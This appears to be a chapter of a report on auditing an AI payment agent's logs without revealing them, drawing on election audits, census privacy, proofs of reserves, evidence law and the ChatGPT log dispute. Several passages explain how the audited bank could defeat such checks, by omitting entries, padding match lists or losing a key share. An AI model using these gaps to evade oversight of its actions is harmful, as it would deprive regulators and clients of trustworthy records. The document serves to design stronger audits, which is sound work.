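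Linking the records and preparing them for analysis took 384 hours of computing. Mistakes caused long delays because nobody could look at the rows to see what had gone wrong. The software treated a sum with one missing value as missing, so most students appeared to have no income. The team fixed the script and lost about six days rerunning it, then lost more than eight days when an analyst used the old version. Another analyst's error gave students the wrong study status. The graphs looked plausible, so the team noticed the error late. By then the servers had gone offline on the agreed date, which left some of the graphs unusable.

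The usual alternative was to release records only in groups of at least three similar people. In a parallel study, that rule removed 10 to 30 per cent of the sample and distorted the results. The joint computation kept everyone in the sample but left a gap in privacy, because the education ministry sent the students' identity numbers directly to the tax office, outside the protocol. It did this to keep the tax data manageable.

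### Agreements and server hosts

The lawyers and officials also needed months. Bogdanov and colleagues had to explain the method to the data protection authority and several government departments. The finance ministry's technical staff reviewed the source code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so they relied on the fact that other researchers accepted it. Separate contracts covered the analysts, the server hosts and the transfer of identity numbers. The hosts promised not to collude, which the protocol assumes but cannot enforce.

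An independent organisation also has to run a server. Jones and Geoghegan consider finding such an organisation the hardest obstacle to using these systems, harder than the cryptography. In an audit, this organisation should not depend on the bank or the processor for business.

### False inputs and mismatched records

A joint computation hides the inputs but doesn't verify them. The bank could read its account statement, find payments that the agent never logged, and add entries for them before the match. It could also fill its list with every possible reference number, so that every payment matched. The bank should therefore commit to its log each day, and the computation should accept only entries from the committed log. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) proposes using Merkle trees to protect the integrity of the lists. A commitment doesn't help if the bank and the processor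 agree to omit the same payment.

Honest records may also fail to match. If one log has 14200 and the other has 14,200.00, the masked values will differ, so a single difference in format could make every payment look missing. A payment just before midnight on the last day of the quarter may fall into different quarters in the two logs. If such mismatches affect one payment in a thousand, they produce 38 apparent omissions among 38,000 payments, enough to hide three real ones. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) describes a method that matches entries within a set distance of each other, such as times a few seconds apart. Its tests went up to 65,536 entries in each list, enough for the large payments but not for the whole log. It would be simpler for the bank to record the processor's reference number when the agent pays.

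The processor also has to know which payments the agent made. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give their agents identities of their own, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If the bank's staff and its agent use the same key, every payment by an employee looks like an agent payment missing from the log.

The results can also expose individual records. If the processor enters a list with one payment, the number of matches shows whether that payment is in the bank's log. Comparing two runs whose lists differ by one payment would reveal the same thing. The parties should fix the lists and the number of runs in advance.

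### Joint checks of agent logs

No one appears to have published a joint computation of this kind on agent records. Current proposals focus on the logs themselves. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation keeps its own signed log containing hashes of each tool call's details. Two organisations could match those hashes only if they had recorded the details in exactly the same form. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a shared tamper-evident log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the signer to that account but doesn't prove that the actions happened. If the bank and the processor sign records that contradict each other, the regulator knows that at least one record is wrong.

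In a small first trial, the bank and the processor could count one day's unmatched payments. They could start with invented records from which the auditor has removed a known number of payments, to check whether the formats match before either side enters a client's data.

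## How elections, censuses and financial supervision verify without disclosure

Joint checks of agent logs are still untested, but some institutions have decades of experience in convincing outsiders that claims about secret records are true. Election officials must show who won without revealing how anyone voted. Census offices publish statistics on every neighbourhood without exposing any household, and bank supervisors vouch for accounts the public never sees. An agent's log only partly meets the conditions these methods depend on.

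### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, people read a random sample of paper ballots to check the machines' count. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. Ballots carry no names, so auditors can normally read them without learning who cast them. One kind of audit, which compares single ballots, works as follows:

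1. Officials draw up a ballot manifest, which lists where they keep every ballot. It might record 71,026 ballots in 350 batches, with 227 in the first. Auditors compare the total with the number of ballots in the election results.
2. Auditors pick ballots at random from the manifest and compare each with the machine's reading of it.
3. They stop when the sample is large enough. Otherwise they keep going, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand. The hand count then replaces the machine count.

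For a risk limit of 10 per cent, and ignoring errors that hurt the winner, the auditors can stop after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4·o₁ + 7·o₂) / m

Here m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. The machine overstated the lead by one vote on o₁ of the sampled ballots and by two votes on o₂.

Suppose the winner leads by 2,000 votes out of 100,000 ballots, so m is 2 per cent. If the sample contains no errors, the auditors can stop after 4.8/0.02 = 240 ballots. Switching one ballot from the loser to the winner changes the lead by two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1 per cent, to produce the wrong winner. The chance that 240 random ballots include none of the misread ones is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9 per cent. If the auditors find a blank ballot that the machines counted for the winner, they must check 70 more ballots. If they find a ballot marked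 for the loser that the machines counted for the winner, they must check 350 more.

Some machines can't report how they read each ballot, so auditors can only look at the votes in the sample, which takes many more ballots in a close race. Lindeman and Stark put the expected number at 3,860 when the winner has 52 per cent, a lead of four points. With a lead of two points, it would be well over 10,000. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1 per cent of 13.7 million ballots, and about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm it. According to *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (2018), Colorado and other states had begun to use risk-limiting audits by then.

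The same arithmetic would suit the bank only for a rule that tolerates some errors, and Rule A, on human approval of large payments, tolerates none.

The bank also has no equivalent of the paper ballot. Voters mark the paper, or can check it, before the machine counts it, but the bank's own software writes the agent's log and no client looks at the entries. Paper ballots are good evidence only if officials protect them. Verified Voting (2020), a group that promotes such audits, asks for reliable storage records, an unbroken chain of custody and public observation. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots.

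### End-to-end verifiable voting

In end-to-end verifiable voting, voters can check that their encrypted ballot is on a public list, and anyone can check that the published result matches the list. Helios, an open-source system for online elections, works this way. A small example uses remainders after division by 23, like the earlier zero-knowledge proof. The election's secret key is 7 and its public key is 2⁷ = 13. To encrypt a vote v (1 for yes, 0 for no), the voter's browser picks a random number r and publishes 2ʳ and 2ᵛ·13ʳ.

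| | Secret vote v | Secret r | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Voter B | 0 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Voter C | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Product | | | 12 | 18 |

Multiplying the encrypted votes adds the votes inside them, so the pair (12, 18) encrypts the total. Three trustees, who hold the pieces 2, 1 and 4 of the secret key, can decrypt this total without decrypting any individual ballot. Working modulo 23, each trustee raises 12 to the power of their piece, which gives 6, 12 and 13, and the product of these is 16. Since 18 is 16 × 4 modulo 23, and 4 is 2², there were two yes votes.

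Zero-knowledge proofs show that every vote is 0 or 1 and that each trustee used the right piece. A dishonest browser could still encrypt a no when the voter chose yes. Before casting the ballot, the voter can catch this by asking the browser to reveal r and checking the encryption. The voter then starts again with a new r. The browser must publish its two numbers before it knows whether the voter will test or cast them.

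The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) uses Helios for binding elections. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key to Their Own Election* reports that its 2025 vote was to fill three directors' and four officers' posts. Three trustees each held a piece of the key, and Helios needed all three pieces. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. In the small example, if the last piece were lost, the other two trustees would get only as far as 6 × 12 = 3, and with numbers of realistic size they could not finish the decryption. Nobody could recover the IACR's result, and according to heise online's *WTF*, the association immediately started a new election.

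Slashdot reports that the IACR will switch to a system in which any two of three trustees can decrypt. The votes can then still be decrypted if one trustee loses a key, but two trustees who collude could read individual votes. Audit designers face the same trade-off if several organisations must act together to open a result. If the result can't be opened without the bank's piece of the key, the bank can stop an unfavourable audit by losing that piece.

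### Who could play the voter's part for an agent

Elections have an answer to the problem of missing entries, because each voter knows one entry that should be on the list. If a share q of voters check and someone removes k ballots at random, the chance that nobody notices is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of voters check their ballots, removing 100 ballots goes unnoticed only 0.6 per cent of the time, but removing one goes unnoticed 95 per cent of the time. Dishonest officials usually need to remove many ballots to change a result, whereas the bank may have only one unapproved payment to hide.

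The bank could let people look up the entries that concern them, with inclusion proofs against the published root. Several people know something about the payment of 14,200 euros:

- The bookkeeper knows that she asked for it and what fee the agent quoted, so she can notice a missing session or a false entry about the fee.
- The supplier knows that the money arrived, though not whether an agent or a person sent it.
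- Employee 17 knows whether he approved it, so he can expose an invented approval. But he works for the bank, which could put pressure on him.

Few people would check by hand, but the client's accounting software could look up every payment automatically, which would bring q close to 100 per cent for clients that use it.

Nobody outside the bank can play this part for Rule B, on opening other clients' files, because they can't see it happen.

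### How the Census Bureau rebuilt its own records

American law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere before the bureau tabulates them. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at the bureau, tested whether those tables revealed individual records in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

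Their method uses each published count to narrow down the possible records. Suppose a block has two residents. One table shows a man in his thirties and a woman in her sixties, another shows one White and one Asian resident, and a third shows that the Asian resident is a woman. Only one pair of records fits all three tables. Using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, the researchers found that only one set of records fitted in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. The rebuilt records give each person's block, sex, age range, race and ethnicity. An attacker can add names by matching the block, sex and age with another database that contains them.

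The people most at risk were the only ones of their sex and age range on the block and also differed from most neighbours in race or ethnicity. About 3.4 million of them lived in blocks where only one set of records fitted the published tables. An attacker with accurate ages and addresses could match 2.4 million of these people to a rebuilt record and correctly infer race and ethnicity for 95 per cent of those matched. Guessing the most common answer on the block was right 2.5 per cent of the time. Swapping half of all households would have reduced the attack's accuracy only to 78 per cent. The bureau's system for 2020 reduced it to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic mix.

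Critics doubted that the threat was serious. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables. The 2023 results showed that 70 per cent of blocks have only one solution when ages are grouped into ranges, so the objection doesn't apply to those blocks. Others pointed out that the attack was right 78 per cent of the time across the whole population, while guessing the most common answer was right 77 per cent of the time. Abowd and colleagues reply that this average doesn't show what happens to people who differ from their neighbours, for whom guessing fails. Their evidence for those people is strong, but the 2.3 million correct identifications amount to less than 1 per cent of the population. Using more of the published tables would probably have exposed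 more people.

### The privacy budget and the accuracy complaints

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to differential privacy. It added noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block, then adjusted the results to remove negative numbers and make the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. It published exact state populations, so the noise could not change how many seats in Congress each state received.

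The Census Bureau (2021) set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. It had used 12.2 in an earlier trial version but raised the value because users wanted more accuracy. An ε of 19.61 formally allows a result to be about 330 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. The demographer Steven Ruggles told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy regard a value that high as pointless. The noise defeated the bureau's own attack, which is evidence that it protects people more than the formal limit guarantees, but a different attack might do better.

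Other researchers objected that the noise distorted the data too much. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reported that trial data were biased against racially mixed areas. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) later found the new method about as accurate as swapping. The new method's errors were generally no larger than those from other causes, such as people the census missed, but they could be large in places with few residents.

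Kenny and colleagues measured the errors without seeing the confidential records. The bureau had released the noisy counts from before the adjustment, and noise of this kind averages out to zero, so the average difference between the final and noisy counts over thousands of areas shows how much the adjustment raised or lowered the figures. A bank that publishes noisy statistics could let outsiders run the same test by releasing the figures from before and after any adjustment.

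### Alabama's lawsuit and the ban on noise

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy and to get the redistricting data sooner. According to the American Redistricting Project, the court refused an injunction on 29 June, and the plaintiffs dropped the case that September. Plaintiffs in a Florida suit challenged the method again in 2025. The Center Square reports that a court dismissed the suit as too late and that the plaintiffs left differential privacy out of their new complaint. The court dismissed that complaint too. The Supreme Court's record of the appeal, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), shows that the justices were due to consider it on 13 November. Neither lawsuit has produced a ruling on whether the use of differential privacy was lawful.

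The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, then banned noise from everything the Census Bureau publishes. The bureau must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding or using wider age groups, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban includes swapping and synthetic data, so the 2030 census can't return to the methods of 2010 either. The bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that public comments will feed into decisions in 2028, and that the bureau has not yet explained how it will measure the risk of exposure under the new rules.

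The order's stated aim is accuracy. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) argues on behalf of people who use public data that the order will reduce the detail of published data without guaranteeing accuracy. Even county figures may become hard to publish for the 33 Kansas counties with fewer than 4,000 residents. Because confidentiality law has not changed, the bureau will probably have to publish less about such places.

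The bank's regulator needs far fewer numbers than a census, and it can avoid this kind of reconstruction by asking for exact totals only for the whole log. But the bank is being audited on its own figures, so it has a motive to falsify them that the Census Bureau lacks. The auditor must therefore worry about falsification as well as the loss of accuracy that mostly concerns census users.

### Bank examinations

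Bank supervisors mostly read the records themselves. Examiners visit the bank, choose loan files, question staff and follow up anything odd, so they can discover problems that no rule describes. Confidentiality law generally bars them from publishing what they find, and the bank usually can't publish its own rating either, so outsiders have to trust the supervisor.

Trust in confidential supervision can fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings unresolved, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The warnings were confidential, so depositors could not have known about them. Examiners had found many of the problems but did not get the bank to fix them in time.

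A regulator with these powers could examine the payment agent's log today. A large client's assessor and an evaluator such as METR have no such power.

### Computing financial risk without revealing positions

Examiners look at banks one at a time, but a crisis can start when many banks hold similar investments. Banks don't want rivals to see their positions. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed that banks use secret sharing to compute totals jointly, such as their combined lending against property.

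The total can show that lending is growing dangerously, but not whether one bank did most of the lending. As in any joint computation, a bank could also enter a false figure, so supervisors would still have to check each bank's figure against its books.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo expected such a system to win "widespread acceptance and adoption in short order" once banks had set one up. Fifteen years later, no financial supervisor appears to use one, probably because supervisors can already demand each bank's figures and add them up. The method would be more useful where no single authority is allowed to see all the data, for instance when the banks are in different countries.

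### Proofs of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, unable to repay billions of dollars to its customers, many others began to publish proofs of reserves to show that they held their customers' coins. An exchange signs a message with the keys to its wallets to prove that it controls them. Anyone can then look up on the public blockchain how many coins those wallets contain.

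The exchange must also show how much it owes. It can do so with a Merkle tree in which every hash comes with a sum. Suppose four customers have balances of 5, 3, 8 and 4 coins:

```
                20
              /    \
             8      12
            / \    /  \
           5   3  8    4
```

The exchange publishes the top hash and the total, 20. The customer with 8 coins receives the hashes and sums for the neighbouring entry of 4 coins and for the left branch, and checks that they combine with her own entry to give the published values. She also learns that some other customer has 4 coins. An exchange can prevent this by using zero-knowledge proofs instead of showing the sums.

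If the exchange holds only 12 coins, it can leave her out, publish a total of 12 and look solvent. The other three customers' checks still succeed, so nobody will discover the omission unless she runs her own check. The exchange could also add an invented customer with a balance of −8, unless it has to prove that no balance is negative. Or it could list everyone correctly and borrow 8 coins for the day. The tree covers only debts to customers, so it doesn't include the loan.

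A proof of assets alone is weak evidence of solvency. In March 2023 the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits. Supervisors do not appear to accept such proofs in place of an examination.

The bank's clients could detect a missing payment the same way an exchange's customers detect a missing balance, but they could not detect a missing approval.

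### What the methods have in common

The methods work best when the set of records is defined, the question is fixed, an outsider knows some of the entries, and someone has the power to open the records if a check fails.

| Condition | Paper-ballot election | US census | Cryptocurrency exchange | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined set of records | ballots in the manifest | households on an address list | customer accounts, but not all debts | sessions, as counted by the bank |
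| Fixed question | who won? | the same form for each household | do assets cover debts? | exact for Rules A and B, less so for Rule C |
| Outsider who knows some entries | the voter, who checks the paper | the household, which can't check its published data | the customer | clients and suppliers, but nobody for Rule B |
| Power to open the records | full hand count | approved researchers, in secure facilities | a court or supervisor | the regulator, but not a client's assessor |

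Other organisations can help the bank come closer to meeting the first condition. Election officials can compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. Similarly, the model provider and the payment processor could report their own totals of calls and transfers directly to the auditor, so that the bank can't define the set of records by itself.

The power to open records is more useful when a rule set in advance triggers it. Election auditors don't need to accuse anyone before they count more ballots, because the stopping rule requires it. The bank and its regulator could similarly agree that if the processor reports even one payment missing from the log, an inspector opens all the agent's sessions for that client and day. The bank then couldn't argue, after seeing the result, that the difference was too small to investigate.

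## Whether regulators and courts accept a proof in place of the records

A regulator or court with the power to demand the bank's records must decide whether to accept a proof instead. This raises three separate legal questions: whether the bank can use a proof as evidence, whether a proof satisfies a duty to keep or hand over records, and whether a proof can limit what a court orders the bank to disclose. A bank can get machine records admitted as evidence fairly easily, but it has much more difficulty avoiding disclosure of the records.

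### Admitting a proof as evidence

Suppose a client sues the bank in an American federal court over the payment of 14,200 euros, and the bank wants to show that an employee approved it. Someone normally has to authenticate the bank's record by testifying that it is what the bank claims it is. Two of the Federal Rules of Evidence let the bank file a written certificate instead. Rule 902(13), in the text published by U.S. Courts, covers records from an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result". A qualified person must certify that the process or system does so, and the bank must notify the other side. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and, according to JD Supra, applies when the copy's hash is identical to the original's.

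These rules suit a committed log. The bank could offer a copy of the session under Rule 902(14), with an inclusion proof that ties it to a root the witnesses signed at the time. It could probably also offer the output of a program that checks a zero-knowledge proof under Rule 902(13), but an expert would have to certify that the program works.

Authentication leaves most other objections open. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* points out that the client could still argue that the material is irrelevant or hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If employee 17 wrote in the log that he had checked the invoice, the note would be hearsay, and even with a proof about the note, the bank would need an exception such as the one for routine business records.

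Rule 1006 comes closest to letting a party submit an answer in place of the records. When records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, a party can prove their content with a summary, a chart or a calculation. "All 38,000 large payments had approval" could be such a calculation. But the party must let its opponents examine or copy the originals, and the judge can order it to bring them to court. A bank that offers a zero-knowledge proof to keep the originals private can't meet that condition unless its opponent agrees not to see them.

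Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, courts must presume that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that the data it covers hasn't changed since. A timestamp is qualified if it comes from a provider that meets the regulation's requirements and operates under official supervision. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption about the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. If a qualified provider stamped the bank's root every evening, a client who accused the bank of backdating its log would have to prove it. The presumption doesn't cover whether the log is complete or true.

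### The stalled rule on machine evidence

American evidence rules have a gap where a machine's output resembles an expert's opinion but no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026): a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. Rule 902(13) does not fill the gap, because it covers only whether the output is authentic, and its notes expressly allow the objection that the output is unreliable.

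In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the standards for expert testimony to such "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters found that term too broad. The committee then drafted a narrower version that covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require the party offering the output to have an expert explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other evidence instead, such as convincing validation tests.

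The committee decided in May 2026 not to put the new version out for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no form of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate because experts must already show that any AI tool they rely on is reliable. But he sees the same gap as the committee when the witness is not an expert.

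The narrower draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A language model that judges whether the agent misstated a fee clearly fits this definition, but a verifier that checks the equations in a zero-knowledge proof may not, even though it fitted the old term "machine-generated". The bank will probably need an expert for either tool, because a judge is unlikely to accept "proof valid" without an explanation of what the proof establishes.

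The draft's explanatory note lists what a court should usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. A zero-knowledge proof does well on reproducibility, since the client's expert can rerun the verifier and get the same answer. The language-model judge would do worse, because the client's expert could not test it on the bank's sessions without seeing them.

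### Duties to keep and hand over records

Even if a court would admit a proof, a bank that offers it may still breach a duty to produce the records themselves. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to the logs.

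These provisions mention access to logs but don't offer a proof as an alternative. The Act protects source code more strongly. An authority can demand a high-risk system's source code only if it is necessary for assessing whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks based on other material have proved insufficient. A legislator who wanted to encourage proofs could apply the same sequence to logs, requiring an authority to ask for a proof first and open the records only if doubt remained. At present, the main protection for logs is the authority's duty to keep what it receives confidential.

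Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The bank's payment agent may not be subject to them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying a business client's invoices. The bank would still have to keep transaction data under money-laundering law, and its supervisor could use its ordinary powers to examine the records. If the bank deleted the data and kept only a proof that it had followed its rules, it would breach money-laundering law and could not produce the records if its supervisor demanded them.

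Data protection law, by contrast, favours disclosing less. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimisation). If a regulator wants to know only whether every payment above 10,000 euros had approval, a proof can establish this without exposing the bookkeeper or the supplier, so the bank has a good argument that copying a million sessions is unnecessary. The argument is weaker when the regulator is looking for practices that nobody has yet described, such as split invoices. The GDPR also allows the bank to hand over personal data when a law obliges it to, so data minimisation affects how much a regulator should request but does not give the bank a general right to refuse.

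The result of a proof can itself be personal data, for example when it concerns a branch whose only client is a sole trader.

### The demand for ChatGPT conversations

In the largest court fight over AI logs, OpenAI offered to search its own records instead of handing them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles for users.

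OpenAI replied that it stored old conversations in compressed form and could not readily search them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample:

| Proposal | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Publishers' proposal, May 2025 | more than 1.4 billion |
| Publishers' later motion | 120 million |
| OpenAI's offer, which the publishers eventually accepted | 20 million |
| OpenAI's proposal to search those 20 million and hand over only relevant ones | perhaps 200 to 1,200 |

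The last row uses the publishers' estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were likely to match their requests, as reported in OpenAI's objection to the court (OpenAI, 2025). The 20 million conversations date from between December 2022 and November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the order didn't affect business customers or those who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The logs of a bank's agent would therefore not have been in the sample.

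In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations, and on 10 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disclosure in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce them with identifying details removed. OpenAI's main objections concerned relevance and privacy. American procedure limits disclosure to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, and OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. It also argued that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters or ask about their immigration status, and what they wrote about their lives remains after their names are removed. OpenAI cited an earlier appeals ruling, *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, which criticised an order to disclose thousands of conversations without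 first limiting them to the relevant ones.

Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that had satisfied her: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. She had also found that conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

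### Redactions, deletions and the sanctions motion

OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

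In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse the company of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and of continuing after Judge Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve everything it would otherwise delete. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. They also say OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs, when it already had 78 million de-identified conversations and tools for searching them. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

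These are one side's allegations. OpenAI told the court that the 78 million were copies from the same pool of conversations as the sample, and that the tool the publishers identified did not do what they asked for. It publicly opposed the preservation order because the order made it keep conversations users had asked it to delete.

The motion also describes a controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts inspected OpenAI's training data on OpenAI's laptops. The room resembled a trusted research environment, except that the company under investigation ran it. The publishers say they counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. An auditor working in a room the bank controlled would face the same risk, whether from bad faith or clumsiness.

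In a brief of 23 October 2026, OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations and the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Both sides have asked Judge Stein to decide the main questions, including fair use, without a trial. Hendrix reports that on 6 November the judge approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups, and that his decision was still pending on 11 November.

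### What a proof would have changed

OpenAI proposed ordinary search terms without a cryptographic proof, so the publishers would have had to trust that it had searched every conversation and handed over every match. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a search that the other side could verify. If OpenAI had made a cryptographic commitment to the 20 million conversations, it could have proved that an agreed program searched all of them and that it handed over every match.

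Such a proof would have been feasible but would have required a lot of computation. If the conversations were about as long as the bank's sessions, hashing them with Poseidon inside the proof would have taken one laptop about 160 days, or a hundred laptops less than two days. Comparing the text with millions of articles would have added to that time, probably by a lot. An enclave would have been much faster, but the publishers would have had to accept the company that ran it.

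The proof would still not have settled most of the dispute. Judge Wang thought that conversations without matches could be relevant, and a proof about matches gives no evidence about them. The two sides also disagree about what to count. A program that looks for verbatim copies would miss answers in which ChatGPT fetched a news article from the web and paraphrased it, and the publishers allege that the sample contains too few such conversations. Part of the sanctions motion concerns conversations that no longer exist. If OpenAI had published a root every day since 2022, the publishers could have counted the deleted entries and seen when each one was created, but they could not have recovered the text.

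### Arguments for accepting a proof

The best argument for letting a proof replace disclosure is proportionality. Judges already have to weigh the value of records against the burden of producing them. A proof would let them do this more precisely by giving them an option between ordering full disclosure and trusting the company's own search. It would also protect the privacy of people who are usually absent from the courtroom, such as the bank's bookkeepers and suppliers, without relying on an opponent's lawyers and experts to guard copies of their data.

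A proof can also cover the whole log instead of a sample. The 20 million conversations were at most about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's logs, if "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion. A representative sample of that size is large enough to estimate a rate, and 24 copies in 20 million would suggest roughly 24,000 in 20 billion. But the sample can't identify the other copies or the articles they came from, and a claim for damages may depend on each article. A program run over the whole log could search for every copy, and a proof would show that it had checked every conversation.

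### Arguments against it

When a proof replaces the records, the opposing party loses the chance to question the evidence. Furman's committee worries about this even for ordinary AI output, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a machine as they would a human expert. The problem is more serious in American criminal trials, where the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert could not explain the basis of an opinion by passing on another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury. If a prosecutor offered a proof about hidden records, the defendant could not tell whether it rested on such statements. A court would therefore probably accept a proof more readily in a civil dispute or a routine inspection than as the main evidence for a conviction.

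The ChatGPT dispute shows why this objection matters in practice. Judge Wang could tell that the redacted conversations were useless because she could look at them. The publishers say they learned about OpenAI's search tools only by questioning its witness a second time. If OpenAI had instead supplied a valid proof of a badly chosen predicate, the judge would have had no conversations to inspect, and the publishers would have had no witness to question.

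Judges also can't assess a circuit themselves. The Estonian officials who reviewed the code for the study of students and taxes had the same difficulty, and relied on other researchers' acceptance of the method. Courts hear experts on DNA evidence, so a judge's lack of expertise doesn't by itself rule out a proof. But both sides need experts who can examine the predicate, the compiler and the circuit, and a small supplier in a dispute over 14,200 euros could hardly afford one. The court could appoint a neutral expert, who could also read a random selection of the sessions that the program had not flagged.

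Liability for a wrong proof is harder to assign than liability for a false document. Suppose a missing constraint lets a false statement pass, and the regulator closes its investigation as a result. The bank could blame the supplier of the proof software, the supplier could blame the bank's engineers for misidentifying payments, and both could point out that the auditor had approved the program. Under Rule 902(13), at least one named person has to certify that the system produces accurate results. A regulator could similarly require a senior manager to sign for each proof, and hold the bank responsible for any errors, whoever wrote the code.

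The regulator would also need a way to discover the error. If the bank deletes its log once the regulator has accepted the proof, nobody can later run a corrected program on the same sessions. A regulator or court that accepts a proof should therefore order the bank to keep the committed log, unread, until the deadline for challenging the result. This would conflict with some clients' erasure requests, so the order would have to state which fields the bank must keep and for how long.
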